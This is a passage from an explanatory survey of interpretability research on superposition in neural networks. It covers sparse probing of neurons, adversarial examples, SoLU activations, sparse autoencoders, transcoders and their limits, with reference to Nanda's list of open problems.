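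Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because even in the smallest model they studied, a layer has 2,048 neurons and so 1.4 billion possible sets of three. They first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of these. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated the process with fewer neurons.

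"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features ranged from parts of speech and programming languages to facts about people. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but this varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, while others split into more specific features. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations and for shouting.

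The clearest evidence of superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security", which the models receive as two tokens. In early layers, many single neurons seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly when it was compared only with other phrases containing one of the same two words. On a wider range of text, these neurons responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases. But adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. Other phrases activate some of the three, sometimes more strongly, but not all of them together. This is one answer to problem 4.29, on how a model can distinguish which feature a polysemantic neuron is responding to.

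Two-token phrases like these are well suited to superposition because only one can end at a given token. The neurons are subject to alternating interference but never represent two such phrases at once, so the example doesn't help in studying simultaneous interference (4.28).

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, a combination that can be a sign of superposition. For example, if 100 features lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.998. A ReLU neuron that responds to one feature and ignores its neighbours then has to amplify a difference of 0.002. To output 1, it needs input weights with a norm of about 500 and a bias of about −500. This combination was much more common in roughly the first quarter of the models' layers, which suggests that superposition is concentrated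 there.

A single neuron was often enough to detect broader properties of a text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, for US patent documents and for the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go programs but not in other languages that also use it. In problem 4.27, Nanda guessed that models record the type of text and then reuse the same space for features specific to each type. These neurons are consistent with the first part of that guess, but they don't show whether the reuse happens.

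Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron's activation at zero to test whether the models use it. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and had little effect on other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A model can therefore barely depend on a neuron that is an excellent indicator of French.

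### How probes mislead

Another question in Problem 4.35 is how confident one can be that a probe has found the model's own feature. This depends heavily on the negative examples. A probe for politicians may learn to detect people in general if it is trained only on politicians and random words, or anything political if it is trained only on the names of politicians and other people.

Even when a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the model may not be using superposition. It could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, each with a single clear meaning. A one-neuron probe would then do badly and a three-neuron probe would do well, as with "social security".

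A good score can hide rare features. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). But less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The random examples in the test contained too few headings to affect the score.

A probe can also miss relevant neurons if they duplicate information from neurons it already uses. Problem 4.31 sets a stricter test, which is to find a set of neurons where altering only those neurons stops the model from detecting the feature. The sum of three neurons is enough to detect "social security", but the model might still recognise the phrase without them.

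### An attempt at full reverse engineering

Problem 4.32 is to work out how the model computes such a feature. In December 2023, Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind attempted this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. An athlete's name usually consists of several tokens that reveal little on their own, so the model has to combine them and look up the sport, and there are far too many athletes for each to have a neuron.

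They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers. After these layers, a linear probe could read off the sport, and later attention heads moved it to the position where the model used it. But they could not explain how the neurons perform the lookup. Their evidence went against the simplest account, in which individual neurons detect combinations of name tokens and directly produce the sport. They concluded that a full explanation in terms of neurons might not be achievable, and that researchers could often do without one if they understood the lookup's inputs and outputs.

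This was a harder test than Nanda's problem 4.32, which concerns a one-layer model. It also involved memorised facts, which may have no simpler description than a list. Its failure therefore doesn't show that features that follow a general rule, such as compound words, are equally hard to reverse engineer.

### Adversarial examples

Problem 4.33 is to use superposition to create an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model fail. Nanda suggested writing a prompt with several features that all strongly activate the same polysemantic neuron. Most later research instead concerns toy models and image classifiers, where the attacker makes small changes to many input values. If each change adds a little interference to the model's reading of the same feature, the total can overcome the negative bias that normally suppresses interference.

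Elhage and colleagues had found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this with stronger attacks. They also found that toy models used less superposition when trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. Other factors besides the amount of superposition also mattered. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

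Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which changes are most effective. Their network compresses its input x linearly to h = Ex and gives class c the score w_c·h. To raise the score of class b relative to class a as much as possible with a change of fixed length, one should change the input in proportion to

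δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

Suppose five classes are arranged in a pentagon, and the input has one number per class, which E maps to that class's direction. To turn class 1 into its neighbour, class 2, this formula lowers the input for class 1 by 0.69 units and raises the input for class 2 by the same amount. It also raises the input for class 3 and lowers the input for class 5, each by 1.12 units. The largest changes are therefore to classes not involved in the intended mistake, which may be why adversarial changes look like noise.

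Stevinson and colleagues found attacks by trial and adjustment, and these closely matched the formula. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one also worked on another, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers with ten classes, overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of attacks well when the final layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

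The evidence for ordinary networks conflicts. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's latents. Training for robustness reduced this number by up to 60% when the task was hard or the network narrow, but increased it by up to a factor of two on easy two-class tasks. In the later layers of one wide image classifier, it rose as much as fourfold. Different tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, a much harder dataset. But both measures also depend on how well the autoencoders work, and neither is a count of the true features.

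Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that robust training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. In a toy model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This is unsurprising given the design, because the weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones and the permitted attack was at least roughly five times the size of a weak feature, so an attacker could easily overwhelm them. Dropping fragile features explains a reduction in superposition in the toy model but not the increases that Bereska and colleagues found.

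Superposition can therefore cause adversarial vulnerability, but Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how often this happens in deep networks in general. None of these experiments produced the kind of prompt Nanda had in mind.

### SoLU and GELU

Problems 4.37 to 4.41 are about whether a different activation function can make neurons easier to interpret. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 Anthropic paper with Nanda among its authors, introduced one called SoLU:

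SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The activation function multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of the layer's exponentiated inputs, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. In a layer of eight neurons, an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the rest gives an output of about 3.5 from that neuron. An input of 2 to each of four neurons and 0 to the rest is a vector of the same length, but gives an output of only 0.44 from each of the four. This should discourage the network from spreading a feature over several neurons.

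"Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU with GELU by having people look briefly at the texts that most strongly activated a neuron and judge whether the texts had something clear in common, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The share of neurons that passed was 35% with GELU and 60% with SoLU, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. Problem 4.37 is to repeat this comparison on Nanda's own small models, with ten texts and one minute per neuron.

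Problem 4.38 is to find a better measure, and later papers give evidence that one is needed. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for which 16 of the 20 most activating texts contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the neuron also responded to a huge variety of other phrases. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions produced coherent top examples about as often as real neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues suggested sparse probes as an automatic alternative, but probes test only for features that someone has thought to label.

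On its own, SoLU made the models perform worse, so the researchers added LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. In the eight-neuron example, LayerNorm gives both outputs a length of 2.83, so the feature spread over four neurons is no longer weaker than the other. The SoLU paper warned that features could stay hidden in this way, spread thinly over neurons and then scaled up again by LayerNorm. Problem 4.39 is to look for this in a one-layer SoLU model. Nanda suggests looking for tokens where a neuron has a small activation before LayerNorm but a large effect on the output, or where the whole layer has a large effect but no single neuron does.

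Gurnee and colleagues thought that attempts to remove superposition, including SoLU, were probably either hiding it or unlikely to be competitive, because superposition seems important to how well language models perform. That argument is not a direct test of SoLU, and it remains unsettled how much of SoLU's gain is a real reduction in superposition. Problem 4.40 offers a cleaner comparison, using Nanda's pairs of SoLU and GELU models. The two models in each pair started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, though Nanda guessed that their neurons would turn out completely different. Problem 4.41 extends the comparison to GELU and ReLU, for which the toy-model results already conflict.

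## Separating features: wider layers, sparse autoencoders and their limits

Problems 4.42 to 4.44 explore adding neurons so that every feature might have one to itself, whereas SoLU changes how neurons respond but not how many there are. Problem 4.42 is to train a small language model whose MLP layers have 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions; the usual ratio is four. For 4.43, Nanda suggests studying an existing model with a ratio of 64, Google's original T5 XXL. It has 11 billion parameters and an architecture that Nanda's software did not support, so Nanda warned of "major infrastructure pain".

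Problem 4.44 is to take a trained model, freeze all its weights except those of one MLP layer, replace each neuron in that layer with ten copies, add some noise and fine-tune. If each copy has a tenth of the original's output weights, the layer at first works almost exactly as before. The noise is necessary because identical copies would receive identical updates and stay identical. With luck, the copies of a polysemantic neuron then specialise in different features.

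### Why more neurons may not be enough

Nanda thought this could fail because a wider model might learn extremely rare features and pack them into the neurons it already uses. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report on toy models, describes another way it could fail. Its model resembles the ReLU output model but has a penalty on hidden activity, which pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight for that feature at the start of training.

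With n features and m neurons, two features start out with their strongest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, so about n²/2m pairs collide. In half of these pairs, the two weights have opposite signs. The output ReLU then removes the interference, so training doesn't push the features onto separate neurons. For 32 features and 120 neurons, this gives about four collisions and two polysemantic neurons. Collisions become rare only when m is around n², or a trillion neurons for a million features. The model assumes that features never occur together, and a commenter expected the effect to shrink or vanish if they did. The report also proposes a remedy much like problem 4.44, with two copies of a neuron instead of ten.

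In their hackathon project, Thaman and colleagues trained models on 32 features with 20 to 120 hidden neurons, and found polysemantic neurons at every width they tried. This is weak evidence on problem 4.42 because the model, as they describe it, has a ReLU only on its output. The hidden layer therefore has no privileged basis, and its neurons would usually be polysemantic even without superposition.

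*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) raises a more general objection. It reports that models trained with only one neuron able to be active at a time had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron detects only feature A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it detects "A or B", the model always has to guess between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

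The example has more features than neurons, so it does not apply directly to a layer with enough neurons for every feature. But Nanda raised the possibility that text contains so many rare features that no practical layer is that wide, in which case the example would apply.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They removed everything a model did not need for a given simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark. The remaining neurons often had a recognisable meaning and few connections between them. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Shi and colleagues still consider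 it an open question whether superposition can be eliminated, and none of the methods they survey reduces it without a loss of capability.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the model as it is and separates the features afterwards. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors x from one layer, and train a second network to rebuild them:

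f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The vector f usually has many more entries than x. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope it will match one feature. The corresponding column of W_d is the latent's direction. The first term of the loss L measures how badly the network rebuilds x, and the second adds up the activations of all the latents, so training favours reconstructions with little total activation. The columns of W_d must have length 1. Otherwise, the network could halve every activation and double every column, halving the penalty without changing the output.

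The toy model's pentagon shows what the penalty does. Suppose x points along one of its five directions. One latent with activation 1 can reconstruct x exactly, but so can the two neighbouring latents with activations of 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the single latent and 3.24λ for the pair, so training pushes towards the single latent.

The penalty also distorts the latents' values. If a feature with value a occurs alone, the loss is smallest when its latent is a − λ/2, which is always too low. Later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input. JumpReLU autoencoders set a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged if it is above it.

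### From artificial data to Claude

In mid-December 2022, a few weeks before Nanda's list appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations using twice as many known directions as dimensions, and checked how closely the autoencoder's directions matched the known ones. The autoencoder recovered nearly all of them over an almost tenfold range of λ, and with dictionaries (sets of latents) from one to eight times the true number of features. Larger dictionaries needed a larger λ. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result.

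Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, so Conjecture's researchers proposed comparing dictionaries of different sizes, since two that are both large enough should contain the same features. When they tried this on a small six-layer language model, the dictionaries' features mostly didn't match. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders needed more training, and regretted publishing a very tentative estimate that the model had over 100,000 features in its 256-dimensional residual stream, because many people had read too much into it.

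Two groups got the method to work on language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, in a project Sharkey supervised, found the latents more interpretable on average than neurons. They measured interpretability with an automated test in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts from the description where the latent will be active.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors, and focused on the one with 4,096. They argue that its typical latent is interpretable, and that several latents have specific effects on the model's output and do not correspond to any neuron. More powerful algorithms for finding sparse explanations exist, but the researchers worried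 that these might find features that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder has roughly the same abilities as an MLP layer, so the model can probably extract whatever the autoencoder can.

In 2024 Anthropic scaled this up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest of three dictionaries had 34 million latents, about 12 million of which were ever active, and each dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents responded to deception, flattery or security holes in code, and when the researchers forced them to high values, the model's output changed accordingly. Shi and colleagues point out that these were selected successes. Anthropic's researchers thought they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features.

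This served the purpose of several of Nanda's problems without solving them as posed. Problems 4.35 and 4.36 require someone to choose a feature and collect examples of it, while an autoencoder proposes features that nobody has named. The automated test gave researchers a measure they could apply to thousands of latents or neurons, as Nanda requested in 4.38. If the autoencoder is trained on MLP activations, each row of W_d lists how much every latent adds to one neuron. Researchers can therefore split a polysemantic neuron's activation on a given text into, say, a Korean part and a citation part (4.29). This does not show how the model computed either part, which is the subject of 4.32.

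### Transcoders

The closest method to problem 4.44 is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to compute an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Like Nanda's widened layer, it can replace the original. But the fine-tuning in 4.44 only rewards better text prediction, so the copied neurons could remain polysemantic. Transcoder training penalises activity, which encourages the features to separate.

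Transcoders also make it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. If latent i has activation fᵢ and writes in direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads direction eⱼ, then i directly contributes fᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ) to j's input. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

Anthropic built such a system for an 18-layer model in 2025, using transcoders whose latents could write to all later layers. Weighted by strength, 61% of the input's influence on the output passed entirely through latents, compared with 37% for transcoders that each covered a single layer. The rest passed through correction terms for what the transcoders failed to reproduce. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers felt the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

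### Splitting, absorption and instability

When researchers make a dictionary wider, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. The split may reflect real distinctions in the model, but the loss can favour splitting even where there are none. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with data generated from two features in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. The number of latents in a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of the number of features in the model.

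Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one feature for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Two latents, each with activation 1, can reconstruct the model's activation for "short" at a penalty of 2λ. But if the second latent points halfway between the two directions, it can do this alone with an activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The latent for "begins with S" then does not activate on "short", although the examples that do activate it all look right.

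Chanin and colleagues found this in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Removing the latent for "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on its own, so that specialised latents cannot fill gaps left by general ones. In one comparison, this cut the rate of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

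Researchers had usually blamed such errors on correlations between features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) instead derives them from how often features occur together. Two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs are uncorrelated, but they still occur together in a quarter of inputs. The theory also predicts that splitting can happen in narrow dictionaries, whereas earlier work expected it only in wide ones.

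The latents can also depend on the random starting weights. In one pair of small dictionaries for GPT-2, 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. This limits the damage from instability, although a label for an unstable latent may not apply in the next training run.

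### High scores without learning

More seriously, the usual scores may not measure anything the autoencoder or the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar scores for trained transformers and ones with random weights.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but restricted the autoencoder, either freezing its latents' directions at random values or letting them move only slightly. In Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions, two common autoencoder designs explained 67% of the variance but recovered three of the directions. A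 third design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them when features occurred at a constant rate.

These controls are only partly random, because the thresholds and much of the encoder still learn. Stricter tests also show a difference between trained and random versions. When Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to control how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. In a transformer trained on chess games, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 on finding properties of the board, compared with 0.11 in a random transformer. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed much of the information about the board.

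Part of the problem is that the loss rewards latents for explaining variance, whether or not the model uses it. Braun and colleagues found an autoencoder that had 593 latents near a single direction, even though that direction had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. When they trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's output as well, it had only two latents near that direction.

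### Detection and steering

If latents are the model's real features, they should be useful for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing the model's output by adding a direction to its activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 concepts in Gemma models. Judges gave the steered text a combined score from 0 to 2 for being fluent, following instructions and containing the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.24, and steering with sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. Simple supervised methods were also better than sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts.

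Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which autoencoders might have an advantage, such as scarce data or wrong labels. In every condition they tested, probes that used autoencoder latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression.

When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the benchmark's automatic labels with supervised selection, steering with the same kind of latents came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though still below prompting. The earlier low steering score therefore came as much from failing to find the right latent as from a fault in the dictionary.

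Both benchmarks also start from concepts that someone has already named, where supervised methods are strongest. Marks and colleagues (2025) tried a task closer to the purpose of autoencoders. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender always predicted profession, then had a person read the 67 latents that mattered most and delete the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group the classifier had served worst rose from 24% to 76%, while deleting 55 random latents changed nothing. Shi and colleagues note that the study did not compare this with removing a direction fitted to gender, so it shows that the latents were useful but not that they were necessary.

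### Nanda and the laboratories

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was at first hopeful about sparse autoencoders. In April 2024, Conmy and Nanda reported in *Activation Steering with SAEs* that a single latent for anger steered GPT-2 XL better than the direction they had extracted it from. For weddings, however, a vector built from the obvious latents was notably worse than the original. That July, in the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda still called sparse autoencoders one of the more interesting areas of the field.

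In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. When it had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data, simple linear probes had worked better. The team still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring what a model represents when one does not know what to look for. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a wider shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from fully reverse engineering models and towards problems where one can measure progress, starting with the simplest method that might work.

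Anthropic has continued to develop transcoders. In May 2026, its researchers gave a language model groups of three to five similar latents and asked it to pick the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.46 when given only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.36 when also given what each latent promoted in the output and which later latents it connected to. A latent's connections therefore provide information about its function that example texts do not, but the researchers consider the problem far from solved.

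Others have begun to decompose the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components, only a few of which should be necessary for any one input. When they allowed the method between half and four times the usual number of components, it always used 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used more latents when more were available. That would remove one of the main objections to dictionaries, that the number of features they find depends on their size. But the model had only 67 million parameters, and a deliberate search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.
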